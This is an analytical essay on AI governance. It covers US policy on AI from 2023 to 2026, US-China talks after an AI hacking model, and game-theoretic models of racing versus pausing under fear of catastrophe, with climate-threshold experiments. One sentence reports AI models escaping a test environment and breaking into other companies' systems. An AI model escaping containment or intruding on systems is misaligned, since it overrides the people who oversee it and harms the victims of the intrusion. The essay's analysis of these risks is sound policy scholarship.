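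A harder problem for Fischer's account is what Reagan knew by January 1984. On 30 December 1983 the CIA judged that Moscow didn't expect a confrontation soon and was exaggerating the danger of war for political gain. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer was on the president's mind in November, but that recollection dates from 2009. Reagan's clearest statement, "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", is in his diary for 14 June 1984. The National Security Archive presents it as his conclusion from a "rather stunning array of indicators", but that phrase comes from a CIA memo written five days later. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published a 1990 intelligence review that found relations had been on a "hair trigger" in 1983. Reagan's comment in that review, "really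 scary", was also a response to the June memo.

The film and the second briefing could have influenced the January speech, but the most detailed reports of Soviet alarm came too late to do so. The events of that autumn probably made Reagan more eager for talks he already wanted. The first missile treaty took almost four more years and a new Soviet leader.

### Washington's view of AI from 2023 to 2026

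American alarm about AI rose sharply in 2023. In March, signatories of an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (reproduced in the Longterm Wiki). In May, the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, President Joe Biden signed the executive order containing the reporting rule.

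Biden's aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that Biden became more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. The film probably changed little, since Biden's staff had already been preparing his executive order on AI for months.

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. Vice President JD Vance then told the Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". That July, the administration wrote in its AI Action Plan that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and Trump later tried to stop states from passing stricter rules by issuing another order, as Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* recounts. The warnings of 2023 had been neither refuted by a discovery nor confirmed by a disaster. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief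 executive, Dario Amodei, complained that it had become fashionable to talk about AI's opportunities rather than doom, even though the real danger had come considerably closer, SiliconANGLE reported.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. Some had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic had discussed the model with officials beforehand. Mythos does not quite fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because part of the government knew about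 it before the public did.

Officials believed Anthropic even though the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk and was fighting it in court, probably in part because others could check the claim. Anthropic gave the model to companies including Apple, Amazon and JPMorgan Chase, and a skilled engineer can confirm that a software flaw is real. Anthropic was also giving up sales by holding the model back.

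The alarm soon met resistance. Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing frontier models on 21 May, six weeks after the Mythos announcement, but cancelled, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a milder version on 2 June without a ceremony. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

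### Did Mythos reopen the talks with China?

The most direct evidence comes from a Los Angeles Times story, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Unnamed officials told the newspaper that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. In May, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue with Beijing and they hadn't seemed particularly interested, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks."

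The timing and subject of the talks are consistent with Mythos having prompted them. A US Treasury official said on 24 April, 17 days after the Mythos announcement, that AI would be on the agenda for the Beijing summit, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Bessent said the aim of the talks was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a concern one would expect after Mythos. A government driven by fear of superintelligence would probably have had a different aim.

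But the two presidents had been planning the Beijing visit since the previous autumn, and leaders need results to announce at a summit. Geopolitechs also suggests motives more to do with competition. American officials thought Chinese models were only months behind. If Washington made its own companies wait for a safety review, it would want Beijing to slow its companies too.

Bessent's explanation supports both accounts. In an interview that Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* transcribes, he described a "step function jump" in ability with Mythos and, moments later, linked the talks to China being substantially behind. Asked about guardrails, Trump said they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. Neither man seemed to think the race itself was the danger.

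Evidence of Chinese alarm is weaker. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", but he was describing their fear of never catching up rather than fear of the model itself.

Mythos is very likely why an administration that had ignored AI talks for over a year wanted them that spring. It can't explain the September agreement on its own. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said AI topped the leaders' agenda that month because of broader concern about catastrophe.

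### Warnings from inside the industry

Some of the loudest warnings about AI in 2026 came from people who build it. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated global mechanism for pausing AI development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (letter reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

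Amodei called for a slowdown in September and asked Congress for binding rules in November. Eva Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a cool response outside Anthropic. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, recounts that Sacks asked why companies that want to slow down need Washington's permission. Sacks later called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let leading companies write rules that suit them. Some on the left share this worry. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

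The critics have a point, because large companies can afford testing and paperwork that would put a small competitor out of business, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the letter's language. Sacks is also right that a company can act alone, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos and OpenAI did when it paused its own training after the July breach. But both companies gave something up by doing so, which counts against the idea that the warnings are only a bid for favourable rules.

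Sacks's harder question is why the signers don't stop for longer. They answer that they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who sincerely feared the technology could give that answer, but so could a company that wanted only to burden its competitors. Officials would do better to judge the proposals by their contents. For example, a rule that applied to the largest developers and spared smaller ones would be unlikely to be an attempt to protect incumbents.

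### Why alarm fades

Successful precautions make a danger look smaller. By June, Anthropic had offered Mythos to another 150 organisations. If they fix the flaws it finds and no major attack follows, many people will remember the danger as a false alarm, like the Y2K computer bug. Politicians also have little to gain from prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saves about 15 dollars of later damage, but they found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief and not for spending on preparedness.

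People also read too much into years without a catastrophe. Suppose an official thinks the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is either 2% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely. Ten years without a catastrophe would happen 82% of the time at the lower risk and 35% of the time at the higher one, so after ten such years the official should still give the higher figure a 30% chance. This calculation assumes that the risk is constant. If each year's models are more capable than the last, those ten years are even weaker evidence that the risk is low.

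Opponents of a rule stay interested because its burden falls on a few companies that follow every draft, while its benefits are spread over everyone. The reported calls to Trump before he cancelled the May signing are an example of this sustained opposition.

### Would a warning shot lead to an agreement?

Many people who worry about AI hope for a *warning shot*, an incident bad enough to convince governments that AI is dangerous but small enough to recover from. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote in a letter that recent AI behaviour should already count as one (New York State Assembly, 2026). They asked AI companies to work together on pacing development.

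Alarm about a technology has led to rules before. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that governance often follows perceived extreme risk, and Geopolitechs lists shocks that led to rules, from nuclear tests to Chernobyl. These accounts leave out the shocks that led to no rules, or did so only years later. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 exposed a Japanese fishing crew to fallout and alarmed much of the world, but the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere came nine years later. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not lead to a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. States adopted one within five months of Chernobyl, after its fallout had crossed borders.

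A shock can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans saw that a rival could reach them with a missile, and their government spent more on missiles and rockets. Mythos could have a similar effect in Beijing, since the obvious response to a powerful American hacking tool is to build one. Even after an accident, governments may disagree about whom to blame. By September, concern about AI was rising in both the United States and China, but each saw the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

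The shocks of 2026 led to talks and an incident channel, which require little of either side and leave both free to race. But Trump was still rejecting international limits in November. A worse incident might change his mind, especially if it harmed both countries and investigators from both could agree on the cause. Even then, governments would need an agreement ready to sign. Congress had years of draft bills to draw on when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, whereas the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* say the tools for a deliberate slowdown don't yet exist.

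## How the fear of catastrophe changes the incentive to race

A government that comes to fear AI may slow its own development, because an uncontrolled AI could ruin everyone. Or it may speed up, because it expects its rival to carry on regardless and would rather win a dangerous race than lose one. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built formal models of this choice, which show how much fear would be enough to stop a race if the models' assumptions hold.

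### Fear against the prize

Most of these models descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety. In this model, disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they know more about each other.

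Their model limits how much teams can fear disaster, though. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Losing is usually worth something in between, but it is also worth 0 if the teams are complete enemies, so they can't fear disaster more than defeat.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, removed that limit in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first country to develop AGI receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose an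 amount *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this increase is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a trust game. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%. The increase is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, so each country would hold back alongside the other only if it judged the cost of acceleration to be above 2.4.

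Neither country in this model would hold back alone, however large *c* is. If either accelerates, both suffer the full harm even if the other finishes first, so a country that holds back alone lowers its chance of winning without preventing any of the harm. The model seems too pessimistic if the danger comes from the winning system, because a careful winner would then avert it.

### How much fear is enough

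Roussel and colleagues make the danger depend on how careful the winner is. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant areas, or to pause. A state that pauses can still win, but it takes every precaution, which slows it down. The model has five quantities:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 for equal rivals.
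- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of catastrophe, *C*, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, so a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If *W* is 1 and *C* is 2, falling from defeat to catastrophe is twice as bad as falling from victory to defeat.
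- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, is how unpredictable the race is. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning.
- The safety level, *s*, is the chance that the winner avoids catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85 for a state that races, which means a 15% risk.

Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. *P* is 1/(1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)) for the leader and 50% for equal rivals. Racing while the other state pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* now stands for (1 − *s*)/*σ*. If *s* is 0.85 and *σ* is 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5, so an equal rival's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%.

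Each state compares its average payoff from pausing with its average payoff from racing. If its rival pauses, it should pause too when *C* reaches what one could call the joint-pause threshold:

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

If its rival races, it should pause only when *C* reaches the lone-pause threshold:

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

For equal rivals with *W* at 1, the joint-pause threshold is about 1.59 (6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1), and the lone-pause threshold is about 8.86.

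They are so far apart because a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe much more when the rival also pauses. A state that joins a pausing rival lowers its chance of winning by 32 percentage points, from 82% to 50%, and removes a 12% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses alone also lowers its chance of winning by 32 points, from 50% to 18%, but it only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12%.

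Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to describe four "worlds". If equal rivals put *C* below 1.59, they are in Preemption, where both race. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in Trust, where a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Above 8.86 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. In Subversion, which requires one state to be well ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

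With *C* at 2, equal rivals are in Trust, and each state's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| **State races** | 0.45 | 0.13 |

In this trust game, a state that pauses gains only 0.05 if its rival also pauses but loses 0.19 if its rival races, so it has to be about 79% sure that its rival will pause before pausing is worthwhile. The more the two states fear catastrophe, the less they need to trust each other, and the threshold falls to 48% if *C* is 3 and to 20% if *C* is 5.

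The thresholds also move a long way when the other quantities change, as the formulas show for equal rivals:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Risk from racing (1 − *s*) | Joint-pause threshold | Lone-pause threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15% | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |

If governments expected an early lead in AGI to bring only temporary gains, the prize for winning would be smaller, and they would need less fear of catastrophe to hold back from racing. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from lasting economic dominance, which is close to asking how large the prize (*W*) is.

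However, the size of the prize and the size of the danger may be linked. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that the usual case for racing rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war between great powers, loss of control or the undermining of liberal democracy. If they are right, a government that thinks *W* is close to 1 should also think *C* is high.

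### Leaders and laggards

Suppose that both states fear catastrophe equally, with *C* still at 2, but one is ahead by 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. The leader's threshold for pausing alone falls to 1.35, so it pauses even if the laggard races, and it still wins 62% of the time. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It would join the pause only if *C* were above 3.56.

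This result is the opposite of what one would expect if states only sought power. It arises because, in the model, a joint pause preserves the leader's 88% chance of winning. In a real pause, the laggard might narrow the gap by copying the leader's methods or building more data centres, and the leader would then have much less reason to agree. American willingness to pause may therefore depend on terms that stop China from catching up, which are the terms China has the most reason to reject.

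States that are behind in a race may not always be reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. In the model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits until the technology is safe unless it catches up with the leader.

### Unequal and mistaken beliefs

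Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C* and treat it as a fact about the world, leaving differing beliefs to future work. But governments clearly disagree about loss of control, and the example of equal rivals with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1 is easy to extend to include that disagreement.

Suppose one state puts *C* at 2 and the other puts it at 1. The less frightened state races whatever its rival does, because it gets 0.57 by racing against a pausing rival and only 0.50 from a joint pause. The more frightened state would join a pause, but it knows its rival will race, and it would pause alone only if it put *C* above 8.86, so both race. Raising the more frightened state's estimate of *C* would change nothing unless it rose above 8.86, but raising the other state's estimate from 1 to 2 would make a joint pause possible.

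Now suppose both states put *C* at 2, but each thinks the other puts it at 1. Each expects the other to race, so both race, although a joint pause would be worth about four times as much to each. Neither discovers its mistake, because each sees the other race, as it expected.

Credible talk could change this outcome, but only if it made each state at least 79% sure that the other is as frightened as it is. Each state would also have to think that the other believes the same about it, since a frightened rival that expects a race will race too. Abraham and colleagues similarly think a shared fear of catastrophe would lead to cooperation only if states could verify each other's commitments and establish common knowledge of the fear. Two states have common knowledge of something when each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

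Telling a rival about one's fears isn't enough, because even a state that plans to race gains from being thought afraid. A state that puts *C* at 1 gets 0.57 if its rival pauses and 0.28 if its rival races, so it would readily claim to be afraid. To be believed, a government needs costly signals, which are actions that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to take.

Two states can both pause even if one fears catastrophe more than the other. A state that puts *C* at 9 pauses whatever its rival does, and a rival that knows this and puts *C* at 2 will pause as well. But a rival that puts *C* at 1 would race and win 82% of the time.

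The less frightened state can also lead the other to lower its safety standards when governments have options besides racing and pausing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that can choose any level of safety. It assumes that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and finds that a democracy takes more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy. That assumption is questionable for AI, since Chinese officials have lately said more about loss of control than American officials have. But the result only requires that one state minds disaster less than the other, whatever its political system.

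### Races that go on for years

States in these models choose once, whereas real governments can change course many times. In a repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and that countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI until it does. With the same numbers as before and *c* at 1, accelerating against a cautious rival is worth a net 1.4 if AGI arrives in that round. If countries have to stick to one pace until AGI arrives, and it has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable as long as the normal pace earns at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating does. If the chance is 50%, the normal pace has to earn at least 1.4 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. The normal pace may not earn more at all, since faster development often means better products sooner.

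Countries that can change course can also punish each other. Both might keep to the normal pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If they care enough about future returns, the threat of this response can keep them cautious, but only if each can tell what the other is doing.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this problem with two companies that want to maximise profits, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each company can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady speed *g* that is lower than 1. While the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both companies'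 profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate *β*. *Pacing* means developing no faster than the safety threshold rises.

What happens depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the average danger a company would face if it raced on from the safety threshold:

| Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing is stable and permanent pacing is not |
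| Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is stable and racing is not |

The lower cutoff reflects the profit growth that the companies give up if they slow down together. The upper cutoff also reflects the ground that a company loses to its rival if it slows down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With the hazard at 0.9, a leading company whose rival races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. The companies are in much the same position as two states in the Trust world, where each would slow down if it expected the other to.

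Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier because companies that pace themselves can then develop faster and give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress also makes AI somewhat less dangerous, which could encourage racing, but Fudenberg and Koh show that, under their assumptions, the smaller loss of growth matters at least as much. Governments that can't yet agree to slow down might therefore make a later agreement easier by paying for safety research now.

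Pacing can also come too late. If the companies are already far beyond the safety threshold, they keep racing because they would lose too much growth and be exposed to too much danger while waiting for safety to catch up. A government that becomes alarmed when capabilities are already far ahead of safety may face the same problem.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company keeps its new models secret for a fixed period before release. A company that starts racing can then build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races too. If *g* is 0.5 and the secrecy period is a year, the lead is worth half a year of development at full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing is stable only if the secrecy period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could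 shorten it.

The companies in the model care only about their lost profits, whereas a government should also care about the people a disaster would kill, which favours restraint. But a government can keep a military programme secret for years, while a company has to release its AI systems to earn money from them, and this secrecy favours racing.

In *Part III* of their study of hardware safeguards for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simpler model in which the speed of detecting cheating also matters. They value continued cooperation at 1 and losing the race at 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains from cheating only if it expects to win more than 74% of the time. Quick detection would keep a cheater's chance of winning close to 50%.

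### When knowing more makes a race worse

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that rivals can make a race more dangerous by telling each other about their progress. In their model, each state has a research capability and gives up some of its performance in the race to make the technology safer. They compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety drastically because a small gain in performance might decide the race.

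The effect is strongest when the better performer always wins. In that case, with enmity at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a leader ahead by 0.45 chooses a safety level of 50%. If it is ahead by only 0.09, it chooses 10%, and the laggard chooses 1%.

Whether public knowledge helps on balance depends on how decisive a small lead is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, public knowledge makes the race safer when their measure of decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. That measure is the inverse of Roussel and colleagues' *σ*, so *σ* values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to 10 and 5. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways. Still, both values are plausible guesses for AI, and they lead to opposite advice about whether governments should reveal their progress.

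The historical evidence for this theory is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Soviet boasts about missiles in 1957 backfired because the United States, which privately believed it was behind, built its own missiles faster. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. But by Emery-Xu and colleagues' own figures, it went on to build up to more than 1,000 by 1965, so a mistaken fear of being behind can't explain most of the build-up. Similarly, Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, but the American project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Learning that a rival is behind may not be enough to end a race that has already begun.

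Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about openness because the companies in their model keep watching each other and can respond to what they see. Each holds back partly because the other would notice if it didn't. States in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose a safety level once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Governments would therefore do better to share details of their progress as part of an agreement than before they have one. They can discuss much earlier how dangerous they think AI is, since that doesn't have to reveal who is ahead.

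### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has measured *W*, *C* or *σ*, and the 15% risk from racing is a guess informed by surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys covering more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. The researchers were judging AI's future in general, not a race between two states. If the true risk from racing were 5%, the joint-pause threshold would be 2.93, and two states that put *C* at 2 would race.

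Another weak point of Roussel and colleagues' model is how it values a joint pause, since one state still wins the race to superintelligence afterward. Two equal states with *W* at 1 are therefore agreeing to an even chance of dominating or being dominated, which isn't what most people mean by a moratorium. Aarne and Petrie assume that cooperation preserves the balance of power, which in their example is worth two thirds as much as winning. Using that value in Roussel and colleagues' example lowers the joint-pause threshold from 1.59 to 0.23, and states that put *C* at 2 need 46% trust instead of 79%. Governments' expectations about what follows a pause may matter as much as their fear of catastrophe.

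Aarne and Petrie also admit that their model wrongly implies that if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, no state would ever cheat, even if it were certain to win. In reality, a state that far ahead could use some of its lead to slow down and take more care. Roussel and colleagues' model has the same problem because it only lets states race or pause. They suggest adding an option to continue development with more attention to safety, which is closer to what AI companies say they already do.

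Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI, *C*, is rising, which would bring a joint pause closer. Their evidence about governments comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, and includes the Bletchley Declaration and the American executive order that Trump later revoked. The alarm over Mythos in 2026 was about hacking rather than losing control, so it may not have raised *C*.

Modeling the race with two players is a reasonable simplification for now, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. More competitors would probably make restraint harder, as Armstrong and colleagues found for competing teams.

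Treating each country as a single decision-maker is harder to defend. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president's party also has elections to win, which can favour policies that are bad for the country in the long run. Elections also affect how far other governments can trust a pause. Suppose the United States and China both put *C* at 2, and China is certain that the current president would keep to a joint pause but thinks the next one has a 30% chance of abandoning it. If a pause is only worth joining when it lasts, China needs to be 79% confident that it will last but is only 70% confident, so it races.

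## What happens when nobody knows where the danger begins

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know where the safety threshold is, so they can choose to stay behind it. Governments don't know how capable an AI system has to be before catastrophe becomes likely. Climate negotiators face a similar problem, and *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows how it affects their chances of a deal.

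The economist Scott Barrett starts with a *danger threshold*, the level of emissions beyond which catastrophe becomes likely. If countries know where it is and the loss from crossing it is large enough, no country gains by doing less than its share, because the catastrophe would hurt it too. Countries then have a coordination problem like the trust game, and a treaty can solve it by setting each country's share. If they don't know where the threshold is, a country that does slightly less adds only slightly to the risk, and the others bear most of that added risk. Each country therefore does less, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma again.

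Even when the threshold is certain, the loss has to be large to keep every country cooperating. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries are better off avoiding the catastrophe if each would otherwise lose more than 50 units. But if each would lose less than 420.5 units, a country is still tempted to abandon the effort, because it would save more by cheating than it would lose in the catastrophe.

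### A small example

The rules of an experiment that Barrett later ran with the economist Astrid Dannenberg show how cooperation breaks down. Ten players each have ten cheap chips worth €0.10 each and ten expensive chips worth €1 each, which they can keep or give to a common project. For every chip given, each player receives €0.05. If the group gives too few chips, each player loses €15.

Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. If each player is giving 15, a player who keeps back one expensive chip saves €0.95 (€1 minus the lost €0.05) but loses €15, so nobody would do it. It is also stable for everyone to give nothing, because one player can't reach 150 alone, but this leaves each player €4 in debt instead of €12.50 in credit. Players who can talk should easily agree to give 15 each.

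Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. The group does best by giving all 200, which leaves each player with €10. But a player who keeps one expensive chip saves €0.95 and raises the chance of losing €15 by only one percentage point, which costs €0.15 on average. The player gains €0.80, while the other nine lose €0.20 each. The same is true of every expensive chip, so all ten players keep theirs, and the total falls to 100. Catastrophe is then certain and the cheap chips no longer reduce the risk, so the players keep those too and end up €4 in debt.

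Uncertainty about the damage doesn't have this effect. If the threshold is 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, withholding the chip needed to reach the threshold still costs €15 on average.

The players can sustain full cooperation despite some uncertainty about the threshold. If it could lie anywhere in a range of *r* chips, each chip lowers the risk by 1/*r*, which is worth €15/*r* to the player who gives it. This is more than €0.95 as long as the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. The range could be wider if the players stood to lose more. With a loss of €95 each, they could sustain full cooperation with a range of 100 chips.

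The economist Martin Weitzman argued that under some assumptions about extreme climate risks, no cost of reducing them is too high. Barrett accepts that on those assumptions every country would act as if at war with climate change, whatever the others did. He instead assumes that people place a limited value on avoiding a catastrophe. Governments that thought AI might cause human extinction could therefore cooperate despite a good deal of uncertainty, but only if they gave that loss enormous weight.

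### What groups of students did

In a 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, the players knew the exact threshold. Each student in a group of six had €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gave less than €120 in total, its members risked losing everything they had left. Five of ten groups reached €120 when the chance of loss was 90%, one of ten did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%. Barrett blames the failures at 90% on a rule that stopped the players from communicating.

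Barrett and Dannenberg let players communicate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), they used the chip game with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. Each player also had a €20 reserve to cover losses. After five practice rounds with changing partners, the players proposed a target for their group, pledged an individual contribution, and then chose what to give. Neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), added three narrower ranges. The table combines the results, with ten groups of ten in each row:

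| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average group total | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
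| 100–200 | €10–20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the damage made no significant difference, but cooperation broke down when the threshold was uncertain enough, at the point the theory predicted. When the threshold could fall anywhere within a range of 10 chips, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid catastrophe still had between a 30% and an 80% chance of doing so. With a range of 20, every group failed.

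The theory predicted less accurately how much people would give. It implied that players facing a wide range would give nothing, but they gave nearly eight chips each on average. Many gave exactly their ten cheap ones, which shows they were willing to cooperate when it cost them little. The two groups that failed with a known threshold and a known loss did so because one player in each gave far less than promised.

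### Results that complicate the picture

Other experiments have found that uncertainty does less damage when players can respond to one another over time. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) used a game much like Milinski's but let players propose group targets, and a group that missed the threshold always lost 90% of its remaining money. All ten groups reached a known threshold of €120. When the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240 with equal odds, groups gave €101 on average and two of ten reached €120. In a third version, players didn't know the odds either, because another student had set them in secret. Those groups gave €83 on average, and none reached €120.

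The second result is weaker evidence of failed cooperation than it looks. The threshold was so uncertain that a group could guarantee safety only by giving all its money, so it would have maximised its expected earnings by giving €100 and accepting a 54% chance of catastrophe. Groups gave about €100. In the chip game, full safety was the best outcome for the group, but groups fell far short of it.

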